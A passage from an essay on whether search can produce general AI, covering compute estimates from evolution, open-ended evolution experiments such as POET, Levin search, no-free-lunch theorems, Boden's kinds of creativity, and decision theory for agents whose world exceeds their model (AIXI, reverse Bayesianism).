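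There are also reasons to expect that engineers could use far less computation than it would take to repeat all of evolution. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it went into metabolism or the contest between parasites and immune systems, which engineers don't need to reproduce. A bigger brain also uses more energy and delays maturity, so selection often didn't favor it. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and say they have no good way to tell which. That uncertainty is too large for the argument to show whether repeating evolution is feasible.

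The effective computation behind leading AI systems has grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review of her forecast. At 10.7-fold a year, a developer who started from GPT-3 in 2020 would reach 10^41 operations in about 2037. But nearly half of those orders of magnitude come from better training methods, which would not obviously reduce the computation needed to simulate evolution. Hardware alone, growing 3.6-fold a year, would take until about 2052, if developers could sustain that pace.

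Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that such numbers mean anything. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he compared them to estimates of energy use. People know in detail how bodies and computers consume power, so nobody would estimate one from the other. He thinks computation looks different only because nobody yet knows how an AGI would use it. This is a good reason not to treat 10^41 as a forecast, but a weaker objection to treating it as a rough ceiling, as Sempere does.

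### Was the Earth lucky?

Everyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This would be true whether intelligence arose on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. In the second case, a faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce intelligence, and an estimate of the amount of search needed would have to include all the planets where it failed.

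Shulman and Bostrom show that the strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand come into existence, each in a numbered room, and you find that your number is ten or lower. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group. Everyone in the small group would have such a low number, but only one in a hundred of the large group would, so the probability that the group is small is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes the large group a hundred times more likely before you consider your room number, which exactly cancels the evidence from that number and leaves the odds even.

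If you apply the self-sampling assumption to evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence of how hard it was, because every such being would observe that it had evolved. If you add the self-indication assumption, and started out thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely, you should now think easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely. That ratio outweighs almost any contrary evidence, which is suspiciously convenient. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest chance to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves should be certain that they live in one.

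Some evidence doesn't depend on this dispute. Any observer's ancestors must have become intelligent, but octopuses and crows didn't have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning and tool use therefore can't have been the lucky step, at least for an animal that already has neurons.

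The evolution of neurons may itself have been unlikely. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, in a wormlike ancestor, and some obscure feature of that animal might have made the later evolution of intelligence possible. No other living species has reached the human level either, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche and wiping out their nearest rivals. The fact that human intelligence evolved therefore doesn't show that it is easy to produce, but Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

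### Why artificial worlds stall

Researchers have run evolution on computers, but so far it has eventually stalled. In Tierra, created by Thomas Ray, and Avida, introduced by Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown, small programs copy themselves. Copying errors produce variants, and those that reproduce faster become more common. Both systems stop programs from overwriting one another's memory. This kept evolution going for longer than in an earlier system without such protection, but it also limited how the programs could affect each other.

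Experiments in the artificial-life world Avida showed that random mutation can build a complex feature if simpler features along the way are also useful. But Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, call such worlds "a far cry from nature", even though one of them, Geb, passed the strictest available test of continuing innovation. Viewers of Geb could see creatures learn to chase each other and not much else. They add that even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms soon exhaust their search space of anything new. After that, more computing time would not help.

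Roli and colleagues think the stalling of Tierra and Avida is to be expected, and they count it as evidence for their view. They deny that evolution searches a fixed space, because each new organism changes what can evolve next. Roli and Kauffman's earlier paper, *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), describes the gap between the evolution of life and artificial systems as "still huge".

Clune agrees that in nature each new species can make room for others, as gazelles did for cheetahs and cheetahs did for the microbes that live inside them. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that programmers have been leaving something out. In nearly all artificial worlds, the creatures evolve while their physical surroundings stay as the researchers made them. A program that plays Go against itself faces ever stronger opponents, but it will never learn to drive, because nothing in the game rewards driving.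 Both explanations fit the stalling. To tell them apart, someone would have to build worlds that keep changing and see whether those stall too.

### Searches that set their own challenges

Rewarding a world generator for producing smarter inhabitants gives the search no guidance at the start. In an example Clune borrows from Stanley and Lehman, nobody could breed bacteria into geniuses by selecting the ones that do best on IQ tests, because they would all fail. A score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. The microwave oven came out of work on radar, and an inventor rewarded only for heating food faster would probably not have worked on radar.

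Novelty search, which Stanley and Lehman invented, drops the goal and keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before. In one experiment, it started with simulated two-legged robots that couldn't walk and produced robots that walked significantly better, on average, than those from a search that selected for walking. Novelty search may keep a useful half-step that a search with a goal would discard because it doesn't yet improve the score. This partly addresses the problem of the robot with the coconut, which gets no sign of progress until the shell breaks. But a person still has to define what counts as behaving differently. Clune, for example, suggests measuring where a robot has been in a simulated San Francisco, so that it would have to learn about stairs, doors and elevators to reach new places.

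Clune and his colleagues went on to generate the challenges as well. Their program, POET, begins with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. Once the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with a small change, such as a wider gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for every robot in the population nor too easy for them. The best performer then continues learning there, while training also continues on the old course. When a robot was stuck at a mediocre level on one course, POET often replaced it with a robot that had learned on another, which then did much better.

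POET could vary only the hills, gaps and tree stumps, so it could not have produced a door or a game of chess. To remove this limit, Clune proposes an encoding that can describe any possible learning environment, which he calls "Darwin Complete". As a first step, his group trained one network to generate practice data for another. The data was unrecognizable to humans, but the second network learned to read handwritten digits from it four times faster than from real examples.

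An encoding that can describe everything also makes the search space much larger, and Clune conceded that the space may be intractable. He didn't know what should score the environments, so his 2019 proposal still lacked an evaluator. He hoped that general AI would eventually appear as the solution to one of the generated challenges, and that people would recognize it.

### Will people just write the learning algorithm?

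Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects search to play a smaller part. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues against the idea that an automated search will do the real design work and produce an AGI whose workings nobody understands. In the comparison he prefers, programmers take the place of evolution and write code that corresponds to the genome. Training corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained model corresponds to an adult.

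Byrnes's best argument is that automated search is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms. Search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm may need weeks on a supercomputer, and it isn't too complicated to write by hand because it works by fairly simple principles, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again. A million trials of the classifier would take less than twenty minutes, while a million week-long trials of a learning algorithm, run one after another, would take about 19,000 years.

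Byrnes also cites precedents for designing by hand rather than by search. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of running an evolutionary search over flying machines. People also wrote the complicated learning algorithm used by AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, except perhaps for the values of some settings. Byrnes sees the architecture searches that impress Clune as similar, because they adjust a design that humans made. The hardest case for his argument is GPT-3, which in a sense learned to learn from the text in its prompt. He accepts this but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI.

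I think Byrnes is right that blind search over learning algorithms is unpromising. His argument that search takes too much computation is weaker against an informed search, such as one where a language model proposes changes to an AI agent's code, because such a search may need far fewer trials. Search also has a large role in his own proposal, in which people write the learning rule but training, which is itself a search, still finds nearly everything the system knows.

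### Are the ingredients already here?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suspects that people don't yet know how to design the learning algorithm. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he sets out what he calls the "conceptual AGI" view, that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent, probability distributions or universal computation. Such ideas tend to depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers speeds up progress only a little. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, gave a median estimate of about 2075 for its arrival, and said that he had almost no idea how much understanding was missing.

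He accepts that a big enough simulated evolution would eventually work, but he thinks setting one up would itself take new ideas and that the first attempts would produce "basically nothing". A shortcut that saves computation may also remove something the search needed. If so, the shortcuts behind Shulman and Bostrom's savings of up to 25 orders of magnitude could make the simulation fail.

Benson-Tilsen is also wary of claims that AGI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play. A program that plays Go against itself uses self-play, but evolution and children's games involve much richer versions of it, so having one form of an ingredient doesn't mean having its most powerful form. Being unable to name an obstacle to AGI also doesn't show that there is none, just as a bridge isn't sound merely because nobody can think of a reason for it to fall.

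Several people disagreed in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post. Max H argued that there can't be many separate hard problems on the way to general intelligence, since evolution solved all of them by inefficient brute force. That underrates what brute force can do in a billion years, and Earth may also have been a very lucky planet. Raemon argued more convincingly that creativity is mostly combining concepts. On this view, very smart people have better building blocks and search more efficiently for the relevant ones. Raemon thought that language models already had most of the tools a moderately smart person uses to come up with ideas. In Raemon's view they lacked persistence and the habit of noticing when their own work was poor, and more varied training would probably supply both.

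The record since 2020 favors Raemon's side so far. Astral Codex Ten finds that AI has kept improving measurably, mostly through more computation, without the paradigm change Yudkowsky had expected. But the same review puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, nearly as much as the gain from hardware and spending, so people were having ideas throughout. It is hard to say whether any of those ideas was "significant" in Benson-Tilsen's sense, because he never gives a way to count them.

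He did propose a test, which was to train a language model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, give it some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about the subject. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, later said he would be surprised if the next generation of models couldn't notice that the same quantity kept appearing in different problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised either, and that the test was confused because physicists had worked out angular momentum long before they had some of the mathematics that now makes it easy to spot.

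He has also named plainer things that he did not expect AI to do soon: come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, and match the language models of the time using 300 times less training data. A system that did the first two but not the third would count as AGI by most standards based on what a system can do. But Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, could still say that it wasn't very intelligent.

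## Can a search find anything outside the space it starts with?

Clune's POET could never have produced a door, because its space of obstacle courses contained none. A search for algorithms can avoid this kind of limit by using a general-purpose programming language, which can express every computable method. Any learning rule or planner that a computer could run can be written as a finite string in Python, for example. A program that writes out all such strings, shortest first, will eventually write each of them, including an AGI if any program would count as one.

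Listing the right program is little help by itself, because nearly all the strings on the list are useless and nothing marks the good ones. A search also needs a way to recognize the right program and reach it in a reasonable time.

### Searching through every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to search through all programs at once. It works on problems where a machine can check a proposed answer, such as finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Finding 89 and 97 takes some work, but checking them takes a single multiplication.

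*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, explains the idea by starting with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which will be faster can run both at half speed, and will have the answer within twice the time the faster one needs. Levin extended this to all programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't have equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, a program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the time, which for a ten-bit program is 1/1,024. No program in the scheme is the beginning of another, and this ensures that the shares add up to no more than one. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops when an answer passes. If p solves the problem in t(p) steps, the whole search takes at most roughly

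2^l(p) × t(p)

steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, includes the time needed to check the answer in t(p). The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the cheapest one sets the limit. Each extra bit doubles the cost, which means that a program ten bits longer is a better bargain only if it runs more than about a thousand times faster.

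A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30. If a 100-bit program needs a million steps to solve the problem, the bound is about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second, about as fast as a leading supercomputer, would need 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Adding twenty bits to the program's length would multiply that time by about a million.

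With the 10^41 operations that Cotra attributed to evolution, Levin's bound covers programs of up to about 136 bits, and only if they run in a single step. Evolution produced genomes many millions of bits long, so it must have been far more efficient than trying whole designs in order of length.

Levin search answers one version of the open-world objection. The designer doesn't need to know what the solution looks like, so the search can return a program built on concepts the designer never had. But it needs a fast evaluator. As *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out, the method automatically penalizes any answer that is hard to test. If testing a candidate for general intelligence took a week, that week would be part of t(p), and the bound would multiply it by 2^l(p).

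The factor 2^l(p) doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Levin search is optimal in the sense that, as the numbers to be factored get larger, its running time grows no faster than the best program's. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* presents a method that reduces the multiplying factor to 5 by searching for proofs that a program does what the problem requires. However, this search adds a constant to the running time that roughly doubles with every bit in the length of the proof. The method also needs a formal definition of the problem, which nobody has for problems like fixing a leaking ceiling.

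### How much guidance is worth

Searching over existing building blocks instead of all programs still leaves a very large number of designs. Suppose a researcher has 100 blocks and wants to build a system from 10 of them. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten. The researcher must then decide which blocks feed their output to which others. Direction matters, since feeding a planner's output to a memory module is different from the reverse, so there are 90 possible connections and 2^90 ways to include or omit them. Together, these choices give about 2 × 10^40 designs. Even at one operation per design, going through them all would take about a fifth of the computation Cotra estimates for evolution, and a real test would require training each system.

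Guidance can greatly reduce such numbers. Suppose the design requires ten successive choices, each with 100 options, only one of which is right. Guessing all ten blindly succeeds once in 100^10 tries, or 10^20. A proposal distribution that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 at every choice succeeds once in 2^10 tries, or 1,024. If something checks each choice before the next is made, even blind guessing takes only 100 guesses per choice on average, or about 1,000 for the whole design.

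| Average number of tries | Check only the finished design | Check after every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 10^20 | 1,000 |
| Right answer has probability 1/2 at each choice | 1,024 | 20 |

A try in the middle column is a complete design, while a try in the last column is a single choice.

The example is a variation on one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where Simon imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, he will need about 500. (The burglar needs half as many tries as the blind guesser because he never repeats a setting.) Simon named two sources of such savings, feedback during the search and previous experience. In a modern AI system, the evaluator provides the feedback and the proposal distribution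 encodes the experience.

Simon's other illustration shows why building blocks help. Two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts, and whenever the phone rings, the piece they are working on falls apart. One first makes stable pieces of about ten parts each, so he loses very little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the other watchmaker takes thousands of times as long. A working building block helps a search in the same way, because the search doesn't have to rediscover how to put it together.

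*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) formalizes both kinds of guidance. It builds on an existing method that examines partial solutions in order of their depth divided by their probability under the proposal distribution. This method finds a solution that is d choices deep and has probability π in at most about d/π steps. For the ten choices above, that is about 10,000 steps, the same work as 1,024 complete designs of ten choices each.

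Their new method also starts fresh searches from promising partial solutions. In the best case, q such starting points cut a search of T steps to on the order of q × T^(1/q) steps. With T = 10^20 and q = 10, this comes to 1,000, the same as for the blind guesser who gets a check after every choice. The hints don't have to be reliable. In one example, the solution lies 100 steps deep in a tree that forks at every step, and halfway down are 1,000 hints, of which 999 are misleading. Following all of them takes about 2 × 10^18 steps, compared with 10^30 for a search that ignores them. But Orseau and colleagues warn against trusting a hint too much. Methods like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, spend most of their time searching below the first promising position they find. If that position is misleading, the time needed to recover can grow doubly exponentially with the depth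 of the solution.

Sometimes the score gives no sign of partial progress, as with the robot and the coconut. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) defines a problem's "coupling width" as the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score moves. It proves that if a search learns about candidates only through their scores, the number of tries it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with this width. For ten coupled choices with 100 options each, the bound is on the order of 99^10, or 9 × 10^19, which is hardly better than blind guessing.

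In one of Silva's examples, the search has to find a hidden number with k binary digits. If k is 100 and the score responds to each digit separately, the best possible search needs 51 tries on average. If the score responds only when a whole group of ten digits is right, the search needs 5,116. If all 100 digits have to be right at once, it needs about 6 × 10^29. But for a closely related class of problems, Silva shows that a solver who reads the data can work out the hidden number with a few arithmetic operations per digit. Newell and Simon's better method for AX + B = CX + D takes a similar approach. The number of guesses grows exponentially for searches that rely on guessing and checking the score, but a system that can understand the problem doesn't have to search that way.

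### Is changing the space a search too?

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) applies her three kinds of creativity to AI. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working out what the rules of an accepted style or theory allow. Transformational creativity means changing the rules, which makes room for ideas that nobody could have had before. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring. To do so, he had to drop the rule that every organic molecule is basically a string of carbon atoms.

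In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Wiggins (2006) argues that search can transform a space of concepts as well as combine concepts and explore the space. If it could not, open-world critics would have found a limit of search. His framework begins with a universe of all possible concepts and adds three sets of rules. The first determines which concepts belong to a particular space, such as chorales in the style of Bach. The second describes how a particular creator moves around that space. An expert organist and a beginner may accept the same rules of harmony, but the organist has a much better technique for finding good chorales. The third set scores the results.

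These rules are themselves strings of symbols, so a program can search among them too. On this account, transformation is exploration of the space of possible rules. The program can score a new set of rules by whether they lead to concepts that the old space lacked and that the existing evaluator rates highly. Kekulé's ring passed such a test because it explained the chemical data, and chemists already judged theories by how well they explained data.

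Boden objects that exploration and transformation still differ, because exploration leaves all the initial rules alone and transformation alters some of them. That description is fair, but search can produce transformation too. Boden's own examples include evolutionary programs in which fixed rules change other rules, and those programs are ordinary algorithms. She also concedes that the line isn't sharp, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. According to *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024), one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. For example, a door lies outside POET's space but inside Python's, so discovering one could count as transformation if the starting point is POET and as exploration if it is Python.

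*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats the difference as one of degree, because a bias in the search can confine it much as a hard rule can. Suppose that in the ten-choice example, the proposal distribution gives the right answer at just one of the choices a chance of one in a million instead of one in two. The average number of tries then rises from 1,024 to about 500 million. If the chance is zero, the search never succeeds, even though the answer is in the space.

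Wiggins assumes that his universe exists and can represent anything, whereas Kauffman and Roli deny that such a universe exists for the uses of a screwdriver. But any use that someone can describe in English is a string of letters, and a trivial rule generates every such string. In 1265 those strings already included "use a screwdriver to short an electrical connection", though nobody could have understood it or recognized it as a good idea. So the argument from toy bricks and sticky tape is a stronger objection to the evaluator than to the generator.

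Giving a search more freedom to change its space can make good results harder to find. Boden describes a program by the computer artist Karl Sims that could nest one picture-making program inside another. It often produced images that looked nothing like their ancestors, but people who tried to steer it toward particular colors or shapes soon got features they didn't want. The sculptor William Latham allowed only minor changes, such as altering a number. He said he could never have imagined the resulting images, but they still looked like his work.

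Boden's best example is a primitive radio that emerged when a team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design physical oscillator circuits. The circuit picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. Its behavior depended on how close the monitor was and on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The team hadn't considered that printed circuit boards can act as aerials. The result counts against some critics' earlier argument that a program can improve a sensor but never produce a new kind of sense, because its designers decide beforehand what sorts of data it can receive.

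This is good evidence against the idea that a search can find only what its designers had in mind. A rule defined the possible circuits, but the search could use physical effects of those circuits that nobody had represented. Boden is more cautious, because she thinks the result depended on too many accidents for anyone to be confident of producing a new sensor on purpose.

A change of space can also make a search much shorter, as the colored squares did for Newell and Simon's checkerboard. Silva's results limit how much a reformulation can save when the search can use only candidates' scores. Under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into the reformulation removes at most one bit of search, so it at most halves the number of candidates left to try. If the shortest solution is 100 bits long, a reformulation with 40 bits of structure still leaves roughly 2^60 candidates in the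 worst case. A reformulation can therefore shorten such a search only if information about the answer is built into it.

Silva's own system works out part of each program from the data without using the score. It found generating programs for 2,383 of 3,914 number sequences and similar patterns, but many of these were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct ones. The shortcut avoids the exponential growth in computation because it can find only certain kinds of program.

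### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general-purpose search. According to these theorems, all search algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has the same weight. A problem here is any assignment of scores to candidates, and an algorithm gets no credit for trying the same candidate twice.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box you open first, it holds a prize in four of the eight. Whatever you find there, each of the other boxes holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Opening a box therefore gives you no information about the others, so no order of opening them is better than any other. The result is the same with more candidates and more possible scores, so a program that always moves toward higher scores does no better on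 average than one that moves toward lower ones.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, thinks the most important lesson is that an algorithm does well if it suits the problems it is likely to face. To find how likely an algorithm is to get a given result, one multiplies its chance of getting that result on each problem by the probability of meeting that problem, then adds up the products. Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, insists that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely.

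The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), though *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) observes that people often cite them to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. The theorems concern average performance over all mathematically possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern, and nobody needs an AGI to do well on that average. They also apply to brains, so if they ruled out AGI, they would rule out human general intelligence too.

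In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show that real problems are unusual. Real datasets compress easily, whereas a random string of bits has at most a 2^(−99) chance of having a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself. Neural networks also favor simple patterns. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and even language models with random weights had some of this preference. When the researchers turned tables of airline delays into images, networks designed for photographs still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. They conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

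Wolpert replies to such arguments that the uneven distribution of real problems doesn't show which algorithm suits them, since it could just as well favor a bad one. A preference for short programs is an assumption about the world. Even choosing the method that worked best on past data relies on such an assumption, and without one it would be no better than choosing the method that worked worst.

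He is right about the logic, but everyone who learns from experience makes some assumption like this, and Goldblum and colleagues have evidence that simplicity suits the data people have collected so far. That evidence supports the assumption less strongly for problems unlike any that people have met. An open-world critic could fairly say that those problems are the ones in dispute, although people have no better guarantee than a machine does when they face them.

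### Where do the proposals and the scores come from?

A person can accept all of this mathematics and still doubt that search leads to AGI. The dispute now is mostly about where a search gets its proposal distribution and its evaluator. If people have to supply both for every new kind of task, the search is a powerful tool, but its users are doing much of the intelligent work. The open-world objection is much weaker if a system can acquire both for itself.

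Language models have changed the proposals available to a search. In 2009 Boden thought that combination, the kind of creativity people find easiest, was the hardest for computers. A program could combine ideas "until kingdom come", but it lacked the world knowledge to find interesting combinations. To see why Macbeth's sleep "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care", a reader has to know about worry, mending and sleeves. One of the best programs of the time used a network of about 30,000 linked words to produce jokes such as calling a depressed train a "low-comotive". Language models now have much of the knowledge that Boden said was missing.

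Whether this is a search over existing methods depends on what "existing" means. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) suggests that Boden would now have to ask whether AI produces real conceptual change or "sophisticated combinational mimicry at scale". In 2025 Bennett predicted that systems like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty, because a novel thing is by definition one with few examples. This confuses the novelty of a whole with the novelty of its parts. A design nobody has seen may consist of ten choices that are each natural in context, and a model that gives each choice a probability of 1/2 will produce the design about once in a thousand tries.

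Bennett's argument is stronger when one of the steps has no precedent, since a model trained on human work may give that step a tiny probability. How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator can check unfinished designs. Suppose a design requires ten choices, and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of getting one of them right and even odds on each of the others. Checking only the finished design takes about 500 million tries, but checking after every choice takes about one million.

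Training can also change the proposal distribution. If developers train a model on solutions that passed a test, the model becomes more likely to propose similar solutions, and steps that were once rare can become routine. In Wiggins's terms, this changes the creator's technique. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a similar process in the first practical versions of Levin search, which reused pieces of programs that had solved easier problems.

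A language model trained on human work starts the search from existing methods but doesn't confine it to them. The search can reach any text or program the model can write, and the human record determines which ones it tries first. That record also supplies a great deal of information. When such a system succeeds, it shows what search can do with that information, which is much less than Levin search would need to show. Chollet would count the information against the system's intelligence.

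A search that can try more designs still needs good proposals for which ones to try. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that human researchers limit today's AI because they can explore only so many learning algorithms, and that an automated search can cover more of them. It surely can, but if there are 10^40 possible designs, a search that tries a million times as many as a person could will still leave almost all of them untried.

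The evaluator is harder to supply. Proof checkers and test suites reliably score mathematics and code, so systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and automatic tests score them, work in those fields. People set the standard for a house or a painting, and they may reject the best new ideas. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whom other doctors reviled for saying that washing their hands could prevent deadly infections after childbirth, and van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. An evaluator trained on the opinions of the time would probably have scored both badly. Wiggins left open how the rules of value should change.

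A search could look for better evaluators, but then something has to score those evaluators. In Semmelweis's case the number of deaths could score them, whatever the doctors thought, just as the behavior of a real circuit could reveal a radio that nobody had asked for. Van Gogh's paintings had no such test. Search works worst on tasks like that, and on tasks where a real-world test exists but takes years.

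## How can an agent be modelled when the world is bigger than its model?

Someone who runs a search has to supply a space of candidates and a way to score them. The standard theory of rational choice, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, similarly requires its user to start with a list of acts, a list of possible states of the world, and the consequence of each act in each state.

Savage's example is an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. A rotten egg in the bowl ruins the other five, while using the saucer means having to wash it. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts are consistent in certain ways behaves as if they were choosing the act f with the highest value of

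Σ P(s) · U(f(s))

Here P(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, f(s) is the consequence of the act in that state, and U measures how much the person values that consequence.

A cook who isn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet can split the egg's two states, good or rotten, into four. This method works for any doubt that someone can put into words, but not for a possibility the cook hasn't thought of, such as a guest being allergic to eggs.

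### Small worlds

*Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis on the limits of Savage's theory, uses the term "state space uncertainty" for cases where the list of possible states is incomplete. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, where a person can't settle on one probability for each state, and from option uncertainty, where they can't tell what an act would lead to in a given state. The open-world argument is mainly about state space uncertainty, because nobody can assign a probability to a state that isn't on their list.

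Savage thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to choose a single policy for one's whole life by considering every possible state of the world, and that people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He therefore restricted his theory to small worlds, simplified situations in which a person can think through every possibility in advance. He could not say how to choose a small world, and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience that precise rules can't fully capture.

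Jaeger used this distinction to separate algorithms from organisms, but Savage thought that people also make decisions by confining their attention to one small world at a time, and that they put off most problems until they arise. If he was right, people differ from a chess program mainly because they can pick a suitable small world and replace it when it stops working. A theory of general intelligence would have to explain that ability.

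### An agent that considers every computable world

An agent wouldn't have to pick a small world if it could consider every possible world at once. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, comes close to this. It treats its environment as an unknown program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI starts with every computable environment and weights each by 2^(−K), as the Legg–Hutter score does, where K is the length of the environment's shortest program. After each observation, it lowers the weight of the environments in which that observation was unlikely. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of expected future reward across all the environments. This gives it the highest possible Legg–Hutter score.

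AIXI's model includes every environment that a program could produce. From the start, it covers both worlds in which an engine block cracks coconuts and worlds in which it doesn't. AIXI needs no concept of a coconut, because it only has to predict strings of symbols. But nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general and AIXI has to average over infinitely many environments.

AIXI also treats the agent and its environment as separate machines that exchange symbols, whereas a real agent is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from AIXI's list. The list includes only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and no program can do this for a world with an AIXI in it, so no amount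 of evidence will add the true environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that several commonly alleged failures of this kind do occur, mainly by studying a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

Even a computable version of AIXI can't fully model a world that contains it. Suppose an agent considers only environments whose programs finish each step within a certain time. The agent has to run all those programs, which takes longer than running any one of them, so a world that contains the agent exceeds the limit. An embedded agent must therefore use an incomplete model of its world.

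### When an unforeseen outcome appears

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes how a person's probabilities could change when something turns up that wasn't on their list of possibilities. It constructs states from acts and consequences, so that each state specifies what every act would lead to. Suppose the owner of the leaking ceiling can plug the hole with a cork or call a roofer, and expects each act to leave the room either dry or wet. Two acts with two possible consequences each give 2², or four, states.

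The owner then learns that trapped water can bring down a ceiling. With "collapse" as a third consequence there are 3², or nine, states, five of which involve a collapse. Karni and Vierø prove that, under their assumptions, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states stay the same:

π′(s₁) / π′(s₂) = π(s₁) / π(s₂)

Here π stands for the probabilities before the discovery and π′ for those after it. The table shows the result for two estimates of the risk of collapse.

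| Result of plugging / result of calling the roofer | Before | After, if collapse gets 20% | After, if collapse gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry / dry | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| Dry / wet | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Wet / dry | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| Wet / wet | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| The five states with a collapse | not listed | 20% | 60% |

In every column, "dry / dry" is nine times as likely as "dry / wet". The theory gets its name because ordinary Bayesian updating works in the opposite direction. If an engineer later ruled out a collapse, the owner would remove the five new states and scale up the probabilities of the other four, which would restore the original numbers.

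The result assumes that the discovery doesn't change which of two acts a person prefers if both acts have the same consequences in all the new states. Only the ratios matter for such a choice. This partly answers Kauffman and Roli's argument that people can't assign probabilities without knowing everything that can happen. The owner's original percentages were wrong, but they still contained usable information about the outcomes the owner knew of.

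Karni and Vierø apply similar rules to other discoveries. Discovering a new act splits each old state into several, whose probabilities add up to that of the old state. People can also discover a link between an act and a consequence they already knew about. When France was trying to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease, but hadn't conceived that one could contribute to the other. Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, so Karni and Vierø reduce the old states' probabilities proportionally and assign the difference to the newly possible states.

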